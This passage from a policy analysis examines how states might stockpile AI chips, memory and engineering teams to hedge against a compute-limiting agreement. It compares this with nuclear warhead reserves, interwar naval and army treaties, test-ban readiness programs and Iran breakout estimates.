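A powered building needs equipment before a state can use it for training, and the state can store that equipment at almost any stage of manufacture. Finished chips save the most time. Components are cheaper, but the state would need the right quantity of each and working factories to assemble them.

### What a state could store

An AI accelerator is the finished chip that goes into a server. A piece of silicon at its center, called the logic die, does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around the die supply it with data. According to SemiAnalysis, the die in an H100 covers 814 square millimeters and works with five 16-gigabyte stacks. A packaging plant mounts the die and stacks on a base with very dense wiring.

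Finished accelerators need the least further work. Engineers mount them in servers, connect power, cooling and network cables, and test the cluster. How scarce they are depends on the country. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. A reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore take less than two days of Nvidia's output but about six weeks of Huawei's.

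Accidental stocks like Microsoft's in 2025 may become more common. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that longer contracts may fix delivery dates in advance, so chips arrive even when a site's power is delayed.

Memory is in short supply everywhere. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, and reports that even Nvidia is planning less memory for next year's flagship chip. The shortage is worse in China, where domestic manufacturers can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Stored memory also has to fit the chip. The stacks that Chinese firms bought in 2024 were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks of an older type, HBM2E. They suit Huawei's Ascend 910C but not its newer 950DT, which needs larger and faster stacks.

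A state with both dies and memory in stock would still have to package and test them. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut dies, to a finished chip, and packaging and testing are only the last part of that. Epoch AI assumes that one in five of Huawei's recent chips failed at this stage. The scarcer component limits how many chips the state can make. A 910C needs two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks, so a million dies with only two million stacks would make at most 250,000 chips.

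Network equipment, including switches, links the chips so that they can work on one training run. Nvidia's current cabinets connect 72 chips at high speed, and a slower network connects the cabinets to each other. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that Huawei is stockpiling switches, but they give no quantity (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis, 2025). Stored switches may suit only the chips they were designed for. The total bandwidth inside an Nvidia cabinet doubles with each generation, so an old switch could slow down new chips.

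A state that stored electrical transformers would avoid the wait for new ones, which is now more than two years for North American buyers. The transformers would have to match the site's voltages, but they would hardly go out of date because the technology changes slowly. Spare parts such as power supplies, pumps and optical modules are easier to get in peacetime. They would matter more after a breakout, when suppliers might refuse to deliver and engineers would have to keep a large cluster running for months with whatever parts they had.

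### Buying ahead of the export controls

Chinese firms have shown how quickly a country can accumulate components when it expects a restriction. After months of press reports that controls were coming, the United States announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China on December 2, 2024, with full compliance required from December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million and the total from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

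These quantities are less certain than the precise figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, but it also starts from roughly 13 million stacks, so its estimate is probably not an independent check. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies report in which industry sources say Huawei thought its stored HBM would cover a year's production. That is broadly consistent with the account by Patel and colleagues, who put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 chips, at least if Huawei held only part of the national stock.

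Outsiders know even less about how much is left. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei, then subtracts the memory Huawei had used by the end of 2025, including what it lost in failed packages. That leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. By the same method, a share of 70 percent would leave enough for 150,000, and a share of 90 percent enough for 410,000. A government that estimated a rival's reserve by subtracting known production from known imports would have the same problem, because a small error in either number causes a large error in the difference.

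Purchases made before the memory deadline appeared lawful, though TrendForce reports that some may have gone through shell companies. Huawei, by contrast, obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in what Patel and colleagues describe as a violation of export controls. Smuggling continued after the deadline. Notebookcheck describes reports of products with loosely attached memory, which buyers could remove and reuse.

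The dies and the memory were useful mainly together. At four stacks per die, 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks, close to the estimated total. But China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, was also producing dies, and by September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected some of them to go unused for lack of memory.

Huawei used the stockpile to keep its factories running rather than holding it for an emergency. Epoch AI expects the last of the foreign memory to go into about 430,000 chips in 2026, after which China will depend on its own HBM and whatever it can smuggle. A manufacturer that expected to lose a supplier would stockpile in this way even if it had no plan to break a later agreement. For a rival, though, the result could be the same as if there had been such a plan. If a compute agreement had come into force in January 2025, China would have entered it with enough memory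 for at least a million unbuilt chips.

Restrictions on equipment have created similar opportunities. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls on chipmaking tools six months late, or never. Chinese companies can use the delay to order years' worth of tools. The memory manufacturer CXMT built up such a stock in 2024, when it expected American restrictions that were then not imposed on it. A compute agreement would probably take much longer than a month to negotiate, so states would have more time to buy. They could limit the rush by agreeing to count everything delivered after an earlier date, such as the day talks began, but this would require delivery records.

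### How a stock loses value

A chip wears mainly while it runs, because of heat and electrical current. In dry, sealed packaging it should last for many years, although moisture can corrode connections and the fans and pumps in stored servers may need replacing. Its value compared with newer chips falls much faster. If new chips become r times as fast each year, a chip stored for t years has this fraction of a new chip's speed:

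relative speed = 1 ÷ r^t

The table uses two rates, Epoch AI's past trend of 1.4 times a year and a doubling each year, which is roughly what Huawei plans for its next two generations. The last column shows a change that helps the owner. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of AI capability about every eight months.

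| Years in storage | Relative speed if r = 1.4 | Relative speed if r = 2 | Computation needed for a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 51% | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 36% | 13% | 4% |
| 5 | 19% | 3% | 0.6% |

How much the loss matters depends on the state's goal. After two years in storage, the same chips could train a model of a fixed capability in about an eighth of the original time. But they would be a poor choice for a state trying to overtake a rival, because the rival would have better algorithms as well as chips two to four times as fast.

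Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia claims its new Rubin generation has 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation before it. If that is right, a site with a fixed power supply would do less than a fifth as much work with stored Blackwell chips as with Rubin chips. A country with plenty of spare power could make up the difference by installing more old chips.

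Keeping a stock of chips up to date would cost more than keeping the building. OpenAI's Abilene site ran an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025, so a 1-gigawatt site would hold roughly 500,000. At about $40,000 each, Epoch AI's approximate price for a recent Nvidia chip, these would cost $20 billion. If each year's chips were 1.4 times as fast as the last for the same price, the state would have to buy about 143,000 new ones annually to keep the stock from falling behind. That would cost $5.7 billion a year, about three times the yearly cost of an empty powered shell of that size.

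A freeze on chip development would end this expense. With r = 1, stored chips would stop losing value relative to the best chips a rival can buy. If a state stored 100,000 new chips two years before a freeze, and chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year until then, its stock would be worth about 51,000 of the latest chips when the freeze began and the same ten years later. Without the freeze, it would be worth fewer than 2,000 of the latest chips after those ten years. If the agreement also stopped research on better algorithms, as MIRI's draft would try to do, the figures in the last column would stop falling too. The stock would then keep its value by either measure, whether its owner hid it or held it by agreement, as in AI 2040's "cold storage".

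If states stopped making chips, a reserve could become more important over time. Suppose that 10 percent of the chips in use failed each year and nobody could replace them. After five years, 59 percent would still work, and a reserve that had equaled 10 percent of the original fleet would equal 17 percent of what remained. The strictest agreements would therefore give states more reason to hoard chips, especially just before the agreements took effect, when a state could still buy the newest chips that anyone would have for years.

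### The warhead reserve

The United States has kept a similar reserve of nuclear warheads since the 1990s. In September 1994 the Clinton administration completed a Nuclear Posture Review whose approach became known as "lead but hedge". The United States would lead toward smaller arsenals but keep the means to rebuild its forces if reform in Russia failed. It therefore stored many of the warheads it took off missiles, and kept missiles that could carry them again. Specialists call putting the warheads back on missiles "uploading".

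The START treaties between Washington and Moscow permitted this. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* explains. The parties counted the warheads loaded on missiles, and they counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. They did not count warheads in storage.

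In February 2026 the U.S. military had about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 were deployed, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The deployed figure exceeds 1,550 because it includes about 300 weapons at bomber bases and 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe. The other 1,930 or so were stored as insurance against technical or geopolitical surprises, according to Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, a Russian version of the article. The United States could thus lawfully hold more warheads in reserve than it deployed. The technical purpose is ordinary, since a fault in one type of warhead could force the military to replace it with another.

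Uploading also depends on work outside the warhead store. Each of the 400 Minuteman III missiles in American silos carries one warhead, and some would need a new payload bus, the part that holds several warheads and releases them toward separate targets. The War Zone notes that the time and cost are uncertain. According to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, 30 of the 76 B-52H bombers would need wiring, connection boxes and switches for nuclear codes. The navy could also reopen four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. Il Giornale gives eight warheads per missile, so those 56 tubes could hold up to 448 more. A state can use stored warheads only as fast as it can prepare missiles and bombers to carry them, and stored chips without a powered building face a similar limit.

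Stored warheads need regular maintenance, partly because their tritium decays, but they do not become less destructive when a rival builds new ones. Stored chips need less maintenance but lose relative value when a rival builds better ones, unless chip development is frozen. Both nuclear powers could already destroy each other within the treaty limits, so uploading stored warheads would add to forces that were already large enough to deter an attack. A state that suddenly installed a large stock of chips, however, might gain an advantage that its rival could not match in time.

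### Since New START expired

The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year. Trump at first called this a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but he later declined and asked for a new treaty, preferably one that included China. On February 11, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. On February 17, U.S. official Christopher Yeaw denied that the two governments had any informal agreement to do so, according to RFE/RL.

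Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* reported that the U.S. Air Force said in February it was ready, if ordered, to add warheads to Minuteman missiles and restore nuclear equipment to all its B-52s. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the navy had already begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. It called them ICBMs, which are land-based, so the report may be unreliable in other details. In October, Balzer's *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) still argued that the administration would be right to upload warheads, which suggests that it had not yet done so on a large scale.

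Russia could also upload its reserve, which could theoretically increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), and it could arm its bombers within hours or days. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could sprint ahead in an uploading race (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

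Each side's reserve has become a reason for the other to worry. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said in July that the treaty had lapsed because Washington wanted to use its "return potential", the Russian term for the capacity to upload. He acknowledged that the United States had not officially announced an increase in warheads, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). His explanation omits that Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and that Trump's wish to include China was a more direct obstacle to an extension. The treaty also lasted its full 15 years while both countries held large reserves, which is some evidence that an agreement can survive hedging when both parties do it and neither can gain a decisive lead by using its reserve first.

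Neither country can now easily check whether the other is uploading. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, U.S. officials thought before the treaty expired that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but they were confident it had not done so on a large scale. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. Its account of the agreement mentions no new limit on deployed or stored warheads.

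## Standby teams and civilian programs with a second use

A reserve of chips is of little use to a state whose engineers no longer know how to run them. In the worked example of a breakout, a standby team saved at most three months, because the example assumed that a government could quickly hire experienced people. After several years without large training runs, there might be few such people to hire. A government could preserve the skills by employing engineers on lawful work that resembled the banned work, and much of the lawful work would be worth doing anyway.

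### The skills a large run needs

Data engineers gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use in training. They could keep most of this skill under almost any compute cap, since developers normally test a mixture of data on small models before using it on a big one.

Distributed-systems engineers divide a model and its data among thousands of chips and try to keep the chips from waiting for one another. This skill depends heavily on scale, because a method that works well on 1,000 chips may leave many chips idle much of the time in a cluster of 100,000.

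Hardware operators keep the cluster running while parts of it fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware. If failures rise in proportion to chip count, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Software can restart most runs automatically from a saved copy, but people have to write that software and fix the faults it can't handle.

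Post-training specialists turn the raw model into a useful one. They train it on examples of good answers, collect people's ratings of its answers, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Engineers can write down some of this knowledge, but much of it is their memory of what went wrong last time. Suppose 15 percent of a team left each year, and the government could replace them only with people who had never worked on a large run. After five years, only 44 percent of the team would have experience of one. AI may make that loss less serious. Scher and colleagues note that some major technology companies say AI models write a substantial fraction of their code. The group's draft agreement would leave existing models in use, so a standby team might be smaller than the teams that do such runs today.

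A team would also be cheap. At an assumed $500,000 each per year, 300 engineers would cost $150 million a year, about a twelfth of what it costs to keep a one-gigawatt shell empty. The best-known AI researchers earn far more, but a government that only wanted to repeat and scale up existing work could probably manage without most of them.

### Lawful work that resembles training

| Program | Closeness to prohibited training | What would have to change | What a ban would destroy |
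|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs below the cap | Very close | The length of the run | Small models for medicine, translation and speech recognition |
| Inference services | Close in hardware, less so in software | Training software, data and often the links between chips | Chatbots, coding assistants and the businesses that rely on them |
| Weather and physics computing | Moderate | Software, data and a post-training team | Storm warnings and research on climate, materials and fusion |
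| Chip design | Distant | A factory would have to make the chips, and another team use them | Better processors for phones, cars and medical equipment |
| AI safety research | Close in post-training, otherwise moderate | The scale and aim of the work | Progress toward making advanced AI safe |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would not limit the number of chips, so a developer could do the largest permitted run on 1,600 H100s or on 100,000. Either run would be interrupted about 14 times at Meta's failure rate. The run on 100,000 chips would last only about seven hours, but it would let engineers practice starting, synchronizing and repairing a cluster of the size they would need for a breakout. It would not give them practice in keeping the cluster running for months. Using so many chips to train a small model would also be strange, and inspectors who had to approve such runs, as they would under the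 draft by Scher and colleagues, could ask why the developer needed them.

American military planners had a similar worry about small nuclear tests in 1978, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating a complete test ban. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), a paper for the chairman warned that if the Soviet Union tested below the level American monitors could detect, its weapon designers would keep their expertise while American designers lost theirs. A compute agreement that openly permitted small runs would at least give both sides the same chance to practice.

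Inference services employ far more operators than training does, and they would keep hardware skills in daily practice at full scale. Inference also overlaps with reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at each task. Operators would not practice synchronizing a whole cluster on one job, because a service can answer each customer with a small group of chips and keep running if another group fails. Banning inference would cause the greatest immediate civilian loss of any measure in the table.

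Engineers in weather and physics programs are used to making thousands of processors work on a single calculation, but usually at higher numerical precision and with no language data. Some forecasters now also use trained models. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast weather model for about four weeks on 32 chips, around the level where monitoring would begin under the draft. A ban on scientific supercomputers would meet military resistance, because the United States uses some of its largest ones to simulate nuclear weapons, which it no longer tests.

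A chip design team's work would take years to affect a breakout. The team matters more under a long agreement, because the state could use it to replace an aging reserve of chips with faster ones.

Safety research is the hardest case. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems from people's comparisons of their behavior, partly to make the systems safer. Companies later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. A government could honestly describe a post-training group as a safety team and still have much of the staff it would need for a breakout. But Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, so banning safety research would stop the work needed to end the halt.

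### The German army under Versailles

Governments have kept standby forces under treaties before. The Treaty of Versailles, in force from January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and abolished conscription. Officers had to serve for 25 years and other ranks for 12. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, wanted long terms to keep Germany from building up a trained reserve. With one-year terms, an army of 96,000 conscripts would release 96,000 trained men each year, compared with about 8,000 under 12-year terms. Marshal Ferdinand Foch of France objected that long-serving professionals could become the officers and sergeants of a much larger force.

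Foch was right. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army from 1920 to 1926, had soldiers learn the duties of the ranks above their own, creating what his officers called an army of leaders. The treaty set no separate limit on sergeants and corporals, so he could also have many of them. In March 1935 Hitler reintroduced conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, up from ten, and in 1939 Germany mobilized about a hundred. Many of the commanders had been Seeckt's soldiers, but the army grew so fast that it was still short of officers.

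Germany could lawfully teach a corporal to command a platoon, but planning for a larger army broke Article 178 of the Treaty of Versailles, which forbade all measures of mobilization. Germany also broke the treaty by hiding a general staff inside an office with a harmless name and by training pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union. In 1935 it expanded its army in open breach of the treaty.

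Seeckt was partly open about what the small army was for. In his preface to a field manual of the early 1920s, he wrote that the manual assumed the strength and weapons of a modern great power, not just those the treaty allowed. But Germany kept the mobilization plans and foreign schools secret, and none of this preparation won support for the treaty, which Germany had signed under threat of invasion.

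The long-service rule reduced the use of a large trained reserve as a hedge but encouraged another kind of hedge. A limit on the size of AI teams might have the same effect if developers responded by keeping only their most experienced staff.

### Japan's convertible ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, and by the early 1930s its existing carriers had used up most of that. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 exempted naval auxiliaries such as tankers and supply ships from its limits only if they had no armor, a design speed of no more than 20 knots and no means of landing aircraft on board.

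Japan designed several auxiliaries so that shipyards could later turn them into aircraft carriers. The first, the submarine tender Taigei, entered service in 1934. The navy then began two more tenders, Tsurugizaki and Takasaki, and the seaplane carriers Chitose and Chiyoda. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits on its fleet under the Washington and London treaties ended two years later. Shipyards converted all five ships after the limits ended, between 1940 and 1944.

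A navy could therefore lawfully build an auxiliary that met the treaty's conditions, even if it meant to rebuild the ship later, and could lawfully convert it after the treaties had expired. Article XIV of the Washington treaty addressed this problem for merchant ships. It forbade preparing them in peacetime to carry weapons, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to six inches, but it did not cover ships that a navy already owned. Japan did break the limits with its Mogami-class cruisers, which it declared at 8,500 tons when they were considerably heavier. Their designers had also planned for larger guns, which the navy installed after the treaties lapsed.

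Japan kept its conversion plans secret, so they could not reassure other countries. The naval general staff had opposed the 1930 treaty, and the government won the staff's reluctant acceptance partly by promising money for forces the treaty did not limit. Spending on this kind of hedge may have helped Japan to join the treaty, but it did not keep Japan in for long.

The plans were also too optimistic. The navy expected to convert Taigei in about three months but took nearly a year, partly because it had to replace the engines and partly because an American bomb hit the ship in dock. By the time Chitose and Chiyoda were ready as carriers, Japan had lost many of its experienced naval pilots, and it couldn't train new ones as fast as it could rebuild a ship.

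### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They relied on public undertakings, without a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, the main arms control question in Washington was whether to resume, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

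On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on September 1, after almost three years without a test. Kennedy told Americans in a broadcast address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that the Soviet Union had prepared secretly for many months and then carried out more than 40 tests in two months. Other counts differ, and the highest is 59, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Big Bang* (2012).

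The Soviet Union broke its word when it resumed nuclear testing, but it violated no legal obligation because no treaty existed. No one had agreed not to prepare for tests, either. Kennedy complained that Soviet diplomats had kept negotiating while the preparations were under way.

The United States was ready to resume underground nuclear tests but not atmospheric ones. Kennedy authorized underground tests on September 5, 1961, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. The first American atmospheric test came on April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Most of the people with atmospheric testing experience had moved to other jobs, and the commander had to recall them. Air & Space Forces Magazine contrasts this with the Soviet Union, which had kept its test programs intact.

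Equipment was also a problem. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, shipped more than 1.3 million pounds of material in six weeks. When the Thor rocket malfunctioned and was unavailable for four months, Sandia's engineers had to design and build a substitute in two months. But the United States was more prepared than the eight months suggest, because Kennedy approved preparations only in the autumn and did not make his final decision until March.

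In the March address, Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. He also rejected observing one while staying ready to test, saying "we cannot keep top-flight scientists concentrating on the preparation of an experiment" that might never happen. He said large laboratories could not stay fully alert while waiting for another country to break an agreement. His administration had studied this option thoroughly and found it impossible.

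### Safeguard C

Eighteen months later, Kennedy promised to do something very similar. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the treaty would make Americans complacent and would support it only with four safeguards. The third, Safeguard C, was to maintain the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric testing promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty. The others were vigorous underground testing, modern laboratories that could attract and keep scientists, and better monitoring of other countries.

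In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that the United States would keep a "posture of readiness" for the banned tests. He addressed the letter to Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Senate's two party leaders, and made it public.

Unlike in 1962, weapon scientists now had lawful work. The moratorium had stopped all their tests, but the treaty let them continue underground, so only the crews and equipment for atmospheric testing had to wait. A complete halt on AI training would likewise leave a standby team with much less to practice on than a cap that permitted smaller runs.

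The United States made its preparations openly. In September 1964 the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* reported from Washington that a rehearsal with unloaded weapons would take place near Johnston Island in the Pacific the following month. It also reported that officials were considering how to resume testing within two or three months. The treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal, so the United States might have been ready to test as soon as it was free to. These preparations did not violate the treaty, which banned explosions and did not mention readiness.

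Sandia joined full-scale exercises in the Pacific every year from 1964 to 1968. B-52 bombers dropped test vehicles carrying devices that imitated the radiation and magnetic effects of a nuclear explosion, and crews in three converted jets practiced collecting the data. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people.

Kennedy was partly right to doubt standby work, because the scientists found the simulations dull. *In Flight*, Mulkin's account of the Los Alamos laboratory's eclipse missions, describes how the scientists asked the Atomic Energy Commission for permission to study cosmic rays and solar eclipses instead. They argued that such flights could replace some exercises and leave the crews just as ready. Like those exercises, an eclipse flight has to put an aircraft full of instruments in the right place at an exact moment. The commission agreed, and in May 1965 the crews flew from American Samoa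 to observe their first eclipse. The flights produced real science, and by September Sandia had its own report on the expedition, *Sandia Corporation Expedition for Airborne Scientific Observation of the Eclipse* (Anderholm, 1965). In 1966 Sandia's aircraft followed an eclipse off Brazil for just over three minutes, while an observer on the ground would have had less than two.

These flights were a civilian program with a second use, and they suggest that such a program can keep a team together better than waiting does. A compute agreement could allow something similar, such as an annual training run below the cap with foreign inspectors present. Rivals would have more reason to object to this than to an exercise with a dummy bomb, which gave American designers no new data about nuclear explosions. Even a small training run produces a working model and may teach engineers something new.

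The readiness program shrank because underground tests turned out to be far more useful than many had expected in 1963, and because keeping ships, islands and aircraft ready was expensive. In October 1969 the two responsible agencies cut the budget, ended their joint exercises and accepted a slower response. Planners then expected to need five or six months for the first tests, and over a year for some high-altitude tests. Sandia dates the end of the program to 1975. In January 1976 President Ford reduced Safeguard C to a "basic capability" and dropped the word "promptly", and the Joint Chiefs judged support for it adequate in 1977. Congress banned spending on Safeguard C in 1993.

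*A Return to U.S. Atmospheric Tests* (1976), an article in the New Zealand student newspaper *Salient*, treated the program's installation on Johnston Atoll as a sign that American tests in the Pacific might resume, though little of the program was left by then. A student newspaper is weak evidence of what governments thought, and neither superpower ever tested in the atmosphere again.

Of these cases, Safeguard C provides the best evidence that declared readiness can help a treaty. The Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, 1963, two weeks after Kennedy's letter. The Congressional Research Service describes his assurances as instrumental in winning over Dirksen and, with him, the Senate. It is harder to judge how much Safeguard C alone contributed, because the letter also covered the other safeguards, Cuba and East Germany, and the treaty received 14 more votes than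 it needed. In 1999 the Joint Chiefs supported a ban on all nuclear tests, again on condition of a package of safeguards that included the ability to resume underground testing, but the Senate rejected that treaty by 51 votes to 48.

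## Judging intent from capability in the assessments of Iran

The United States announced that it would stay ready to test in the atmosphere, so nobody had to infer its intention. Iran has always denied wanting nuclear weapons, and for more than twenty years other governments have had to judge its intentions from what it built, bought and hid. They have mostly agreed about its capabilities but disagreed about what it had decided to do. Since June 2025 the United States and Israel have attacked Iran twice.

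### The 2007 estimate

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had used nuclear material for years without reporting it. By 2005 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

The agencies partly reversed themselves in November 2007 in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate to high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

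A footnote defined the halted program as weapon design, weaponization (turning nuclear material into a working explosive) and covert work on uranium. The definition left out Iran's declared enrichment plant, which was the main target of UN sanctions. According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), the agencies changed their view after new intelligence arrived in the first half of 2007. They checked whether Iran had planted it and wrote an annex on other ways to interpret it.

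The agencies' estimate of capability changed much less. They thought Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009 at the earliest, but that this was very unlikely and 2010 to 2015 was more probable. Iran had stopped weapon design but was still enriching uranium, which was the slower task.

President Bush published the main findings in December, and the first clause got most of the attention. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a great victory. Bush found that European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions was fading. Stephen Hadley, his national security adviser, later suggested a pie chart that sized each question by its importance, with a larger slice for whether Iran was enriching uranium than for whether it was weaponizing. That would have helped, because the published text never explained that the supply of bomb material would determine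 how soon Iran could build a bomb.

Critics also asked how long the agencies would take to notice a restart if they had needed four years to notice the halt. The agencies were not sure they would notice one quickly, and they described any decision to give up the bomb as "inherently reversible". Still, Treverton reports that senior officials repeated the agencies' central finding through early 2012 and that new information tended to confirm it.

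### What the inspectors concluded

The IAEA (2011) reviewed evidence from governments, its own inspectors and Iran, and found it "overall, credible". It reported that Iran had worked toward a nuclear explosive under a structured program until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might be continuing.

Four years later, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that the coordinated effort had ended by the end of 2003. Some activity had continued, but the agency had no credible sign of any after 2009. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

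This mostly matches the American estimate, but the IAEA concluded that Iran had run computer models of a nuclear explosive between 2005 and 2009, whereas the American agencies had moderate confidence that the weapons program had not restarted by mid-2007. The calculations were incomplete and fragmentary, and whether a few people modelling an explosive counts as a program depends partly on the definition.

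Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* complains that the IAEA merely restated its 2011 evidence on most of the report's 12 topics because Iran had disclosed so little. The criticism is fair, but governments had by then concluded a deal that limited what Iran could do and did not depend on a full account of what Iran had once intended.

### The one-year standard and how to calculate it

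Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American negotiators wanted to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that before the deal it needed two or three months. The JCPOA let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and required it to put most of the others in monitored storage. It also limited Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium to about 200 kilograms and capped enrichment at 3.67 percent.

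Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed with purity f into P kilograms of product with purity p, and leaves W kilograms of waste with purity w. Then:

F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w), and W = F − P

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

time = SWU ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly SWU of each)

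The last line has the same form as the training-time formula, with centrifuges in place of chips. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as one bomb's worth, which is the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If each IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The table shows how long they would take to make one bomb's worth from different starting material.

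| Purity of feed | Purity of waste | Feed needed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 0.3% | 6,060 | 5,360 | 14 months |
| 5% | 0.7% | 580 | 1,200 | 3 months |
| 20% | 5% | 157 | 260 | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 49 | 62 | 5 days |

Iran's permitted stock under the JCPOA already represented about 950 SWU. Subtracting that from the first row leaves about 4,400 SWU, or a little under 12 months, so the limits closely fit the one-year standard.

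Enriching uranium from 60 percent to 90 percent takes only about 1 percent of the work needed to get there from natural uranium, even though 60 is just two thirds of 90. Most of the effort in enrichment goes into separating out the unwanted uranium-238, and a plant starting at 60 percent has far less material to process. It would need less than 50 kilograms, compared with about six tons of natural uranium, to produce the same amount of 90 percent uranium.

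Real plants would take longer than the times in the table, because operators would have to rearrange pipes and fill the machines first. But with a small plant of 170 advanced centrifuges that each did 5 SWU a year, Iran could turn 60 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than four weeks.

### From bomb material to a weapon

None of these times includes making a weapon. Reuters' *Iran's strongest card in nuclear talks* (2026) points out that the enriched uranium is a gas, which chemists would have to turn into metal. Machinists would then have to shape the metal, and engineers would have to add a source of neutrons to start the chain reaction and surround the metal with explosives that fire almost simultaneously. To put the device on a missile, they would also have to make it small enough to fit and strong enough to survive re-entry. Estimates range from a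 few months for a crude device to a year or more for a missile warhead.

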